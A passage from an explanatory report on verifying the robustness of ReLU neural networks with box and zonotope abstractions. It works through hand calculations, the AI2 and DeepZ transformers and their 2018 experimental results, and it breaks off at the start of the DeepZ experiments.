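# Zonotope and box abstractions for verifying ReLU networks: where precision is lost and why certified robustness is not monotone

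## Robustness verification, boxes and zonotopes

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about what a trained network does. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), the most studied of these is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the network's answer. Tests cannot establish this, because each test covers one input and even a tiny neighbourhood of one photograph contains infinitely many others. A verifier instead passes the whole neighbourhood through the network in a single computation, using a geometric shape that a computer can store as a short list of numbers and update at every layer. Boxes and zonotopes are two of the shapes that require the least computation.

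### Local robustness

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network alternates affine layers and ReLU layers. An affine layer maps its input vector x to Wx + b, where the weight matrix W and bias vector b are fixed after training. A ReLU layer applies max(0, t) to each coordinate t, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Each coordinate of a layer is called a neuron. In a classifier, the last layer has one output per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest output.

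Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, use a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂

x₅ = max(0, x₃) and x₆ = max(0, x₄)

o₀ = x₅ + x₆ + 0.5 and o₁ = 2x₅ − x₆ − 1

For the input (0.3, 0.4), the hidden values are x₅ = 0.7 and x₆ = 0. The outputs are then o₀ = 1.2 and o₁ = 0.4, so the network predicts class 0.

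Now fix an input x that the network assigns to class y, and a perturbation size ε, the largest change allowed to each coordinate. The inputs x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i form a cube of half-width ε around x. The network f is locally robust at x for this ε if

f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0

for every x′ in the cube and every class j other than y. In words, the output for y stays above all the others. A smaller cube lies inside a larger one, so a network that is robust at one perturbation size is robust at every smaller size too. The property says nothing about inputs far from x. Global robustness, which compares pairs of inputs anywhere in the input space, is strictly stronger and much harder to prove: Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, report that local tools cope with thousands of neurons where earlier global ones stopped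 at tens.

The small network can be analyzed exactly by hand. Subtracting the outputs gives o₀ − o₁ = −x₅ + 2x₆ + 1.5. Over the cube around (0.3, 0.4), x₅ is at most 0.7 + 2ε and x₆ is at least 0, so the difference is at least 0.8 − 2ε. It reaches that value at the corner (0.3 + ε, 0.4 + ε), where x₄ = −0.1 and so x₆ = 0. The network is therefore robust for every ε below 0.4, and at ε = 0.4 the two outputs are equal at that corner.

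This shortcut is not available for larger networks. Each ReLU can be on or off, so the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete, as Singh and colleagues note, citing a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues.

### Abstract interpretation: soundness and precision

Verifiers that have to scale give up exactness. Most use abstract interpretation, a framework Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. The verifier works with one fixed family of shapes. Abstraction takes the set of inputs and returns a shape that contains it. Each layer has an abstract transformer, a rule that maps a shape before the layer to a shape containing every possible output of that layer. Concretisation, written γ, maps a stored description to the set it represents. For example, the numbers 0 and 3, read as an interval,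 represent all the reals from 0 to 3. The verifier abstracts the cube, applies the transformers in order, and checks whether every point of the last shape satisfies the property.

A transformer T for a layer f is sound if, for every shape D,

f(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(T(D)).

It may add points that the layer could never produce, but it never leaves one out. Soundness survives composition, so the last shape contains every output the network can produce on the cube. If all of that shape lies on the right side of the decision boundary, the true outputs do as well, and the verifier has a proof. (The proof concerns the network as a function on real numbers. Albarghouthi points to work showing that rounding in machine arithmetic can undo a guarantee of this kind.)

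Precision is separate from soundness and depends on how many impossible points the shape includes. One shape is more precise than another if the set it represents lies inside the other's. A transformer that always returned the whole space would be sound but too imprecise to prove anything.

This means that a failed proof does not show that the network is fragile. Albarghouthi gives the example of two outputs with computed ranges [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4]. The second is always larger, so the proof is complete. If the ranges are instead [0.1, 0.2] and [0.15, 0.4], they overlap between 0.15 and 0.2 and the proof fails, even though the overlap may consist entirely of values that no input produces. Showing that the network is fragile requires an actual input in the cube that the network misclassifies. A verifier that finds neither a proof nor such an input returns "unknown".

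### Boxes

A box assigns each variable an interval [l, u], independently of the others. The cube of half-width ε is a box with the interval [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε] for coordinate i, so abstracting it loses no precision. Analysis with boxes is also called interval bound propagation (IBP).

The transformers are short. If variable i has an interval with centre cᵢ and half-width rᵢ, then the affine combination Σ wᵢxᵢ + b has an interval with

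centre Σ wᵢcᵢ + b and half-width Σ |wᵢ| rᵢ.

For a ReLU, the interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Given a box as input, both rules return the tightest possible interval for each output, but they lose the relation between outputs.

In the small network at ε = 0.3, the inputs range over [0, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.7], which gives x₃ ∈ [0.1, 1.3] and x₄ ∈ [−0.7, 0.5]. Each interval is as tight as possible, but the box contains the point (x₃, x₄) = (1.3, 0.5), which would need x₁ = 0.9, well outside its input range. After the ReLUs, x₅ ∈ [0.1, 1.3] and x₆ ∈ [0, 0.5], and the outputs are o₀ ∈ [0.6, 2.3] and o₁ ∈ [−1.3, 1.6]. The output intervals overlap, so comparing them can't prove robustness, although the network is robust up to ε = 0.4.

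For small ε, the lower end of o₀ is 1.2 − 2ε and the upper end of o₁ is 0.4 + 4ε, so the ranges separate only when ε is below 2/15, about 0.133. Singh and colleagues suggest that the box would succeed at 0.15, but that is slightly too large for this comparison, because the lower end is then 0.9 and the upper end 1.0. The comparison is imprecise because it pairs the smallest o₀, which occurs when x₅ = 0.1, with the largest o₁, which occurs when x₅ = 1.3, and x₅ cannot take both values at once.

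A different final check removes the loss. The subtraction o₀ − o₁ is affine, so a verifier can fold it into the last layer and bound −x₅ + 2x₆ + 1.5 directly. The same box for x₅ and x₆ now gives a lower bound of −1.3 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.2, the true minimum, and in general 0.8 − 2ε. The certified radius, meaning a perturbation size at which a given verifier proves robustness, can now be arbitrarily close to 0.4. A claim that "the box fails" on some network is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the verifier compared the outputs.

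Folding works for the last layer because nothing non-linear follows it. In earlier layers, separate intervals permanently lose precision. The standard example is x − x, computed as y = −x and then x + y. For x ∈ [0, 1], the box gives [−1, 1], although the result is always zero.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps the missing relations by writing every variable in terms of common unknowns. Each variable gets an affine form

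x = a₀ + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₘeₘ,

in which a₀ is the centre, the aᵢ are fixed coefficients, and each eᵢ is a noise symbol, an unknown that ranges over [−1, 1]. (Many papers write ε for noise symbols too, and some call them generators.) The noise symbols are common to all variables. When two variables contain the same symbol they are correlated, because moving that symbol moves both of them.

A zonotope is a polytope symmetric about its centre. The pair (1 + e₁, 2 + e₂) has no shared symbol and is an axis-aligned square. The pair (2 + e₁, 2 + e₁) is a diagonal line segment, since its coordinates are always equal, and (2 + e₁, 3 + e₁ + e₂) is a parallelogram. Every box is a zonotope with a separate symbol for each variable, so the interval [l, u] becomes (l + u)/2 + ((u − l)/2)e.

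The range of a single variable follows from its affine form at once. The form is largest when every symbol with a positive coefficient equals 1 and every symbol with a negative coefficient equals −1, and smallest in the opposite case, so the range is

[a₀ − Σ|aᵢ|, a₀ + Σ|aᵢ|].

Affine layers are exact for zonotopes. Collect the centres in a vector c and the coefficients in a matrix G, so that the zonotope is the set of all points Ge + c with every coordinate of e in [−1, 1]. Applying the layer to such a point gives

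W(Ge + c) + b = (WG)e + (Wc + b),

which is again a centre plus a weighted sum of the same symbols. The new zonotope, with matrix WG and centre Wc + b, contains the true outputs and nothing else. The image of a box under the same layer is in general a tilted shape, and a box has to enclose it with sides parallel to the axes.

A two-layer calculation shows the difference. Let x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let the next layer compute z₁ + z₂.

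| Quantity | Box | Affine form | Range of the affine form |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [−1, 1] | e₁ | [−1, 1] |
| x₂ | [−1, 1] | e₂ | [−1, 1] |
| z₁ = x₁ + x₂ | [−2, 2] | e₁ + e₂ | [−2, 2] |
| z₂ = x₁ − x₂ | [−2, 2] | e₁ − e₂ | [−2, 2] |
| z₁ + z₂ | [−4, 4] | 2e₁ | [−2, 2] |

The box and the zonotope give the same range for each variable up to z₁ and z₂. In the last row, box arithmetic adds [−2, 2] to [−2, 2] and gets [−4, 4]. Adding the affine forms cancels the e₂ terms and leaves 2e₁, whose range [−2, 2] is exact because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. The reachable points in the (z₁, z₂) plane form a diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2) and area 8, which the zonotope represents exactly. The box is the square around this diamond and has area 16. Its upper bound of 4 comes from the corner (2, 2), which is unreachable because it would require x₁ = 2.

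The final check uses the same cancellation. To show that one output stays above another, the verifier subtracts their affine forms and tests whether the lower bound of the difference is positive. Comparing the two outputs' ranges instead would lose the correlations between them.

Zonotopes take more storage and time than boxes. For each variable, a box stores two numbers, while a zonotope stores one coefficient per noise symbol, and the number of symbols can grow as the analysis moves through the network.

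Zonotopes were used in program analysis before they were applied to neural networks. Comba and Stolfi (1993), in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*, proposed computing with affine forms instead of intervals, because tracking correlations between operands gives much tighter bounds. Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions*, made affine forms with shared noise symbols into an abstract domain (a family of shapes together with its transformers) and used it to bound the variables of numerical programs. *Quadratic Zonotopes* (2014) describes the main use in program analysis as checking critical systems that compute in floating point. It also notes a difficulty that arises with neural networks too, which is that two zonotopes in general have no least upper bound, so the designer of an analysis must choose how to enclose them. Albarghouthi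 credits Gehr and colleagues (2018) with the first use of zonotopes for neural networks.

### Stable and unstable ReLUs

Zonotopes handle affine layers exactly, so all of their imprecision on a ReLU network comes from the ReLUs. The effect of each ReLU depends on the computed range [l, u] of its input. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU leaves the affine form unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the output is the constant 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and the ReLU adds no imprecision. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. It is active for some inputs in the computed range and inactive for others, and no single affine form describes both.

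An imprecise affine layer can cause a stable neuron to be classified as unstable, because stability is judged from the computed bounds. For example, adding a bias of 3 to the last row of the table gives the next neuron the input z₁ + z₂ + 3. The true range of this input is [1, 5], which the zonotope computes exactly, so the neuron is stable. The box computes [−1, 7], so it treats the neuron as unstable and passes on [0, 7].

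Picture the graph of the ReLU over [l, u], with the input on the horizontal axis and the output y on the vertical one. It runs flat along the axis from (l, 0) to the origin, then turns and climbs at 45 degrees to (u, u). A convex shape that contains this bent line must also contain the straight segment between its two ends. Filling in the area between that segment and the bend gives a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), described by three inequalities:

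y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation. It is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, so it is the tightest convex enclosure of a single neuron considered alone. In the small network, x₄ has range [−0.7, 0.5], so the top edge gives the bound y ≤ (5x + 3.5)/12.

Relaxing each neuron separately loses precision, even with exact inputs and the best triangle for each neuron. Suppose we apply ReLU to z₁ and z₂ from the table and add the results. The true sum lies between 0 and 2. Both neurons have the range [−2, 2], so their triangles allow outputs up to (z₁ + 2)/2 and (z₂ + 2)/2. These upper bounds add up to (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2, or x₁ + 2, which has a maximum of 3. This exceeds the true maximum by half the width of the true range, because each triangle ignores the other neuron's value. The box gives an upper bound of 4.

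A triangle has no centre of symmetry, so it is not a zonotope. An analysis can keep the triangle by attaching linear inequalities to the noise symbols, but then it has to solve a linear program to find the range of each variable instead of adding up absolute values. An analysis that stays with plain zonotopes must approximate the unstable ReLU by some larger symmetric shape, and there is no best one, so designers choose by rule of thumb. On the small network at ε = 0.3, one such choice by Singh and colleagues leads to

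o₀ − o₁ = (12.1 − 0.6e₁ − 6.6e₂ + 3.5e₃)/12,

where e₃ is a new symbol for the approximation error at x₆. The lower end is (12.1 − 10.7)/12, about 0.117. That is enough for a proof, and the separate output ranges of the same zonotope, [0.56, 2.05] and [−1.05, 1.64], would not have been. It is nevertheless weaker than the 0.2 that the box gives once the subtraction is folded into the last layer. The more expressive shape is not automatically the more precise one, because the box places the output of an unstable ReLU at or above zero and the zonotope's enclosure here dips below it.

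Enlarging the input cube changes the bounds l and u throughout the network, and therefore the enclosure of every unstable ReLU. An analysis is monotone if enlarging the input set never removes points from the output set it returns. If the analysis is monotone and the final check is fixed, a proof at one perturbation size guarantees a proof at every smaller size. Without monotonicity, the proof can fail at a smaller size.

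## Splitting and joining at each ReLU: AI2

A ReLU is affine on each side of zero, so a verifier can cut a zonotope at zero, treat the two parts separately, and enclose the results in a single zonotope again. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, in *AI2* (2018), built an analyzer of the same name on this idea. Its transformer for neuron i takes a zonotope Z and returns

(Z ⊓ {xᵢ ≥ 0}) ⊔ gᵢ(Z ⊓ {xᵢ < 0}).

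The meet ⊓ returns a zonotope containing the part of Z that satisfies a condition. The map gᵢ sets coordinate i to zero. The join ⊔ returns a zonotope containing both of its arguments. Since gᵢ is affine and therefore exact, all the imprecision comes from the meet and the join. If the neuron is stable, one of the two parts is empty and there is nothing to join. Boxes and general polyhedra also have meets and joins, so AI2 can run with those shapes.

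### The worked example

Gehr and colleagues illustrate the transformer on a network with one layer and two inputs. They enclose the four inputs (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) in the zonotope

x₁ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and x₂ = 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃.

The affine part of the layer computes v₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and v₂ = x₂, which gives

v₁ = 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃ and v₂ = 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃.

The range of v₁ is [−2, 2] and the range of v₂ is [1, 3], so only the first neuron is unstable. In the (v₁, v₂) plane the zonotope is a hexagon with corners (−2, 2), (−1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (−1, 3). AI2 then applies the first ReLU in three steps.

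1. **Meet.** For the part with v₁ ≥ 0, Gehr and colleagues keep both formulas and restrict e₂ to [0, 1]. This gives a smaller hexagon with corners (−1, 2), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 3). For the part with v₁ < 0 they restrict e₂ to [−1, 0].
2. **Set to zero.** The positive part stays as it is. The negative part collapses to the vertical segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3).
3. **Join.** The segment already lies inside the smaller hexagon, so the join returns that hexagon.

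The second ReLU changes nothing, because v₂ is at least 1. The last step is to check that the second output y₂ is never less than the first output y₁. Subtracting the affine forms gives y₂ − y₁ = 2 + e₃ − e₂, which is at least 0 because e₃ ≥ −1 and e₂ ≤ 1. The bound is tight, since the two outputs are equal at the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2). A box cannot prove this property, because it computes y₁ ∈ [0, 3] and y₂ ∈ [1, 3], which allows y₂ − y₁ to be as low as −2.

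### What the cut loses

The exact positive part of the large hexagon is a pentagon with corners (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 3). It has no centre of symmetry, so it is not a zonotope. The hexagon that replaces it has area 4 instead of 3, and the extra triangle extends to (−1, 2). AI2 therefore cannot prove that y₁ ≥ 0 in this example, although ReLU outputs are never negative and the box abstraction proves the bound immediately.

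Another zonotope would have avoided this failure. The square [0, 2] × [1, 3] also contains the pentagon and has area 4. With it, the verifier can prove y₁ ≥ 0 but not y₂ ≥ y₁, because the square includes the point (2, 1). The overlap of the square and the hexagon is exactly the pentagon. A smallest enclosing zonotope would have to lie inside both shapes, so it would be the pentagon itself, which is not a zonotope. So there is no smallest one, and the right choice depends on the property the verifier has to prove later. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010) describes this as a known drawback of zonotopes in general.

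Their own remedy keeps the affine forms and shrinks the ranges of the noise symbols as far as the condition allows. In their example, x = 5 + 5e₁ and y = x² − x, which affine arithmetic encloses as y = 32.5 + 45e₁ + 12.5e₂. The condition y ≤ 0 implies e₁ ≤ −20/45, which shrinks the range of x from [0, 10] to about [0, 2.8]. The condition y ≥ 0 implies only e₁ ≥ −1, which was already known, so the ranges stay the same.

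The same happens in the AI2 example if the verifier applies this rule literally. The condition v₁ ≥ 0 means e₂ ≥ 0.5e₃ − 0.5e₁, and the right-hand side can be as low as −1, so the condition alone does not restrict e₂ to [0, 1]. The restriction is still sound because every point of the pentagon has a representation with e₂ ≥ 0. For example, (e₁, e₂, e₃) = (1, −0.5, −1) and (0, 0.5, 0) both give the point (0.5, 2).

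### What the join loses

In the example the join added no points, because one part contained the other. Usually neither part contains the other. Take two zonotopes, the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Any convex shape containing both must contain the triangle between them. Adding a fourth corner at (1, 1), (1, −1) or (−1, 1) turns this triangle into a parallelogram. All three parallelograms have area 1, twice that of the triangle, and they have only the triangle in common. Again there is no smallest enclosing zonotope, and comparing areas does not single one out. *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008) gives a single pair of affine forms with infinitely many minimal upper bounds.

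A smaller area is not always better either, as Goubault and Putot show with a function that returns x + 1 for x ≥ 0 and x − 1 otherwise. For x = e₁ in [−1, 1], the graph consists of two parallel segments. The tightest parallelogram around them has area 2, but its description uses new noise symbols instead of e₁. The enclosure y = e₁ + η, with one new symbol η, has area 4 and contains the tighter one. If the program then subtracts the original input e₁ from y, the larger enclosure gives [−1, 1], the best possible interval, while the smaller one gives [−3, 3] because its noise symbols are not linked to e₁.

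One of the joins that Goubault and Putot propose takes little computation but loses a lot of precision. For each noise symbol, it compares the coefficients in the two parts, keeps the one closer to zero, and drops the symbol if the signs differ. It then adds a new symbol to each variable to cover any missing range. At an unstable ReLU, this rule removes every correlation between the neuron's output and the rest of the network, because the part set to zero has only zero coefficients. If the input is e₁, the output becomes 0.5 + 0.5η, where η is the new symbol. This is the same interval, [0, 1], that a box would return.

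This matters for AI2 because its zonotopes come from Apron, a library of abstract domains that contains an early version of Goubault and Putot's work. *An accurate join for zonotopes, preserving affine input/output relations* proposes a join that preserves some of the linear relations that a convex hull would keep but the classical join can lose.

### One neuron after another

AI2 applies its transformer to the neurons of a layer one at a time, passing each result to the next neuron, so any points that one step adds become inputs to the next. In the triangle example, both segments have a second coordinate between 0 and 1. If the join returns the parallelogram with the corner (1, −1), the second coordinate ranges over [−1, 1]. A ReLU on that coordinate is then unstable, although its true input is never negative, and the verifier has to cut and join again. If the join returns the square instead,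 the second ReLU is exact. For the same reason, the order in which the verifier processes the neurons can affect the result.

Processing the neurons in sequence also takes a lot of computation. A layer with 200 unstable neurons needs 200 rounds of meet and join, each on the zonotope from the previous round. Ghorbal and colleagues give a single operation a worst-case complexity quadratic in the number of noise symbols, provided that each symbol is constrained only by its own interval. The number of symbols can also grow with every join. The faster join adds up to one symbol per variable, and a more precise one by Goubault and Putot adds one for every symbol that describes the input, plus one for the centre. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) instead used transformers that process all neurons of a layer in parallel.

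### Keeping several zonotopes

The verifier can postpone the join by storing the parts as a list. The list represents the union of its members, so storing both segments of the triangle example adds no points. The verifier must then process each member separately at every later layer, and the final property has to hold for all of them. Each unstable ReLU can double the length of the list, so 20 of them can produce more than a million zonotopes.

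AI2 therefore uses bounded powersets, which are lists with at most N members. When a list exceeds this limit, AI2 repeatedly joins the two members whose bounding boxes have the closest centres until at most N remain. This rule of thumb does not measure how many points the join will add.

Powersets reduce only the precision lost in joins. In the worked example, a list containing the smaller hexagon and the segment represents the same set as the hexagon alone. That set still includes (−1, 2), and the proof of y₁ ≥ 0 still fails, because the error arose in the meet.

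AI2 uses the same operations for max pooling layers, which replace each small rectangle of neurons with its largest value. For a 2 × 2 rectangle, it distinguishes four cases, one for each neuron that could be the largest. For the case where x₁ is the largest, it takes the meet with x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≥ x₃ and x₁ ≥ x₄, then applies an affine map that keeps x₁ and removes the other three. It joins the four results and moves on to the next rectangle. One output can require cuts along several conditions and a join of four shapes, whereas a ReLU needs a cut along one condition and a join of two.

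### The 2018 experiments

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks for MNIST (greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They used a brightening perturbation with a parameter δ, in which each pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ may independently rise to any value up to 1 and the other pixels stay fixed. The resulting set is a box, but not the cube of half-width ε from the definition of local robustness. A larger δ lets more pixels change and allows larger changes. In one image of an 8, δ = 0.085 affects 84 pixels.

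The AI2 evaluation used ten images per dataset and six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085, giving 60 properties for each network. The largest fully connected networks had nine layers of 200 neurons.

| Properties proved on the 9 × 200 network | Box | One zonotope | Up to 64 zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 60 | 35 of 60 | more than 35 |

On MNIST the box proved nothing above δ = 0.005. Most of the improvement comes from replacing boxes with zonotopes, and keeping 64 zonotopes adds much less. The exact gain is uncertain because Gehr and colleagues also write that the powerset proved more than the single zonotope at each of four values of δ, which would require at least 47 proofs on MNIST instead of 45.

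The pattern was similar on convolutional networks, the largest with 53,000 neurons. On MNIST, the box proved no property with δ of 0.025 or more, while the zonotope proved 80% at both 0.025 and 0.045. The zonotope's advantage was smaller on the CIFAR-10 network, where both shapes proved the same properties at the two largest values of δ. These percentages are coarse because there were only ten images for each δ.

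Verification with a single zonotope took less than 10 seconds per property on average on the fully connected MNIST networks, and with powersets it took up to a few minutes. On the convolutional networks, it took at most 1.5 minutes for MNIST and an hour for CIFAR-10. With general polyhedra, which have an exact meet, it took several days on the smallest networks.

Gehr and colleagues also compared AI2 with Reluplex, an exact solver that, given enough time, returns either a proof or a counterexample. With a limit of one hour per property, Reluplex did about as well as AI2 on networks of up to 600 neurons. On the MNIST network with six layers of 200 neurons, Reluplex proved 3 of the 60 properties, while AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57. On the 9 × 200 network, Reluplex proved none but found counterexamples to some of the properties, which AI2 by design cannot do.

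The AI2 paper's last experiment compares ways of training robust networks. For each of 20 images, it takes the direction in which a standard attack moves the image and searches for the longest stretch along it that AI2 can certify. The average length was 0.026 for an ordinary network and 0.209 for one trained against a multi-step version of the attack. Two other defences averaged only 0.031 and 0.042. The experiment used binary search, which can miss a longer certifiable stretch if the analysis is not monotone, and the paper does not show that AI2 is monotone.

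Newer verifiers soon surpassed AI2. Within the same year as AI2, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepZ as more scalable and more precise than earlier verifiers. DeepZ replaced AI2's way of handling a ReLU by enclosing the graph of each unstable ReLU directly, without a cut or a join. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) introduced Charon, which solved more brightening properties than AI2 did with either one zonotope or powersets of 64, and in less time. Later work still uses AI2's example as an illustration, for instance *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026).

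## One parallelogram per ReLU: DeepZ

For each unstable ReLU, DeepZ encloses the function's graph over [l, u] in a single parallelogram, which determines the output's affine form. The rule uses only l and u and changes only that output's form, so a verifier can process the neurons of a layer in any order or all at once.

### Deriving the transformer

Let x be the input of an unstable ReLU, with computed range [l, u], and let y = max(0, x). DeepZ describes y as a multiple of x plus an independent error,

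y = λx + c + d·e,

where e is a new noise symbol. For a given x, the output may then lie anywhere between λx + c − d and λx + c + d. As x moves from l to u, these limits trace two parallel lines of slope λ. Together with the vertical lines at l and u, they bound a parallelogram, and the transformer is sound if the parallelogram contains the ReLU's graph.

For a slope λ between 0 and 1, the difference max(0, x) − λx equals −λl at x = l, falls to 0 at x = 0, and rises to (1 − λ)u at x = u. The lower line can therefore pass through the origin, and the upper line must lie above it by the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u, which is the vertical height of the parallelogram. Slopes outside [0, 1] need taller parallelograms.

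Albarghouthi pictures the family as a box that the designer shears. At λ = 0 the lines are horizontal and the shape is the box's own enclosure, with y between 0 and u. At λ = 1 it is a diagonal band between y = x and y = x − l. The area is the height times the width u − l, and in the DeepZ paper Singh and colleagues write it as two formulas:

A₁(λ) = (1 − λ)·u·(u − l) for 0 ≤ λ ≤ u/(u − l)

A₂(λ) = λ·(−l)·(u − l) for u/(u − l) ≤ λ ≤ 1

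The first area shrinks as the slope increases, and the second grows. They meet at λ = u/(u − l), where the upper line passes through both ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest parallelogram of the family. Its height is −ul/(u − l). Writing μ for half of that,

μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

the two lines are y = λx and y = λx + 2μ, and the output is

y = λx + μ + μe.

For an input x = e₁ with range [−1, 1], this gives λ = 1/2, μ = 1/4 and y = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂. For the same neuron, the fast join described for AI2 gives 0.5 + 0.5η, which does not depend on e₁.

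The DeepZ parallelogram has a vertical height of −ul/(u − l) and a width of u − l, so its area is −ul. The triangle relaxation has a base of length −l and a height of u, so its area is −ul/2, half as much. Both shapes have the same top edge, and the parallelogram's extra area lies below the ReLU's graph in two regions. For negative x, the region between the line λx and the axis contains negative outputs. For positive x, the region between λx and x contains outputs smaller than the input.

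Applying the parallelogram to a ReLU takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols and adds one new symbol. Theparallelogram's slope depends on l and u, so it changes with the perturbation size. DeepZ also accounts for rounding by replacing every coefficient with a narrow interval and rounding the ends outward, so its proofs hold for floating-point arithmetic. Singh and colleagues build similar parallelograms for the sigmoid and tanh functions.

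### Impossible negative outputs

The range of y under this transformer is [λl, u]. The upper end is exact, but the lower end is negative, and a ReLU never outputs a negative value. Applying a second ReLU does not fix this. The table shows the results, calculated by hand, for a network that applies ReLU repeatedly to a value x in [−1, 1] with nothing in between.

| ReLUs applied | Slope of the last one | Affine form of the output | Zonotope range | Box range |
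|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4 | [−1/2, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 + e₁/3 + e₂/6 + e₃/6 | [−1/3, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 + e₁/4 + e₂/8 + e₃/8 + e₄/8 | [−1/4, 1] | [0, 1] |

With u = 1, a lower bound of −1/k becomes −1/(k + 1) at the next ReLU. The bound approaches 0 but never reaches it, while the box has the exact range after one ReLU. Every ReLU after the first leaves its input unchanged in the real network, but in the zonotope each one adds a noise symbol and shrinks the coefficient of the original input, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4.

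The loss is larger for a neuron that is off over most of its range. For [−9, 1], DeepZ uses λ = 0.1 and returns [−0.9, 1], almost twice as wide as the true range [0, 1]. The parallelogram's area is 9, only slightly less than the box's 10, and the zonotope's only other advantage is that its output still depends weakly on the input.

Negative outputs also affect the next layer. If the next neuron computes y + 0.3, its true input is at least 0.3, so its ReLU is stable. But the zonotope allows y in [−1/2, 1], which gives a lower bound of −0.2, so the verifier has to approximate that ReLU too. Some later analyses remove the negative part by keeping a box alongside the zonotope.

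### Lost links between neurons

Boxes lose precision in a different place. Suppose two neurons have identical weights and both receive x = e₁ in [−1, 1]. Their outputs are always equal, so the difference is 0. DeepZ computes

y₁ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂

y₂ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃

and therefore y₁ − y₂ = 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃, with range [−1/2, 1/2]. The box subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1].

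The e₁ terms cancel in the difference, so the zonotope keeps part of the link between the two outputs, but the error terms do not cancel. The two approximation errors are equal at every input, but DeepZ gives each neuron its own noise symbol, which lets the errors vary independently. The triangle relaxation is no tighter here, because at x = 0 it allows each output to be anything from 0 to 1/2, so the difference can again reach 1/2 in either direction.

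Something similar happens when a verifier compares two runs of one network on slightly different inputs, as global robustness requires. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues still use the DeepZ-style ReLU step, with one new symbol per unstable neuron. They also keep a third zonotope for the difference Δ = x − y between the runs, and update it directly at each ReLU using the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − Δ), rather than relying on subtracting the other two zonotopes. Their tool handles networks with 500 ReLUs.

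The two hand calculations together show that neither shape is always tighter. For a single ReLU on [−1, 1], the parallelogram contains the point (−1, −1/2), which the box excludes, and the box contains (−1, 1), which the parallelogram excludes. Albarghouthi calls the two enclosures incomparable, even though the parallelogram has half the box's area.

### Why the smallest area need not give the best bound

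Singh and colleagues prove that their slope gives the smallest area among all transformers that change only the form of y. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) derives the same slope by minimising the largest error of a linear approximation to the ReLU. The two criteria agree because the parallelogram's width is fixed, so a smaller area means a smaller height. Both criteria concern a single neuron, but verification depends on a tight bound at the end of the network.

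The small two-input network from the start of the report shows the difference. At ε = 0.3 its only unstable neuron has the input x₄ in [−0.7, 0.5], and DeepZ's slope is 5/12. This is the choice that produced the lower bound of 0.117 on o₀ − o₁, where the true minimum is 0.2. Now leave the slope open. The output x₆ enters the difference −x₅ + 2x₆ + 1.5 with a positive weight, so only the lower line x₆ ≥ λx₄ matters for the minimum. Substituting it gives

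0.8 − 0.2λ + (0.6λ − 0.3)e₁ − (0.6λ + 0.3)e₂.

For λ up to 1/2, the absolute values of the two coefficients add up to 0.6, and the lower bound is 0.2 − 0.2λ. The best slope is therefore 0, which gives the exact minimum of 0.2. The parallelogram with slope 0 has an area of 0.6, compared with 0.35 for DeepZ's.

The best slope depends on the weights of later layers, which a rule based only on l and u cannot take into account. For the two identical ReLUs, only the height of the parallelogram matters, so DeepZ's slope is the best in the family. But in a network with a skip connection, a later layer might compute y − x, which is never negative, and only λ = 1 gives the exact lower bound of 0. For x in [−1, 1], DeepZ's slope gives a lower bound of −1/2, and a slope of 0 gives −1.

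A verifier could instead minimise the volume of the whole zonotope. Singh and colleagues reject this because it takes too much computation. The verifier also could not treat each neuron separately, and volume would still be a proxy for the final bound.

### The 2018 experiments

Singh and colleagues evaluated DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes per run. They perturbed each image within the cube of half-width ε, whereas the AI2 evaluation used brightening perturbations.

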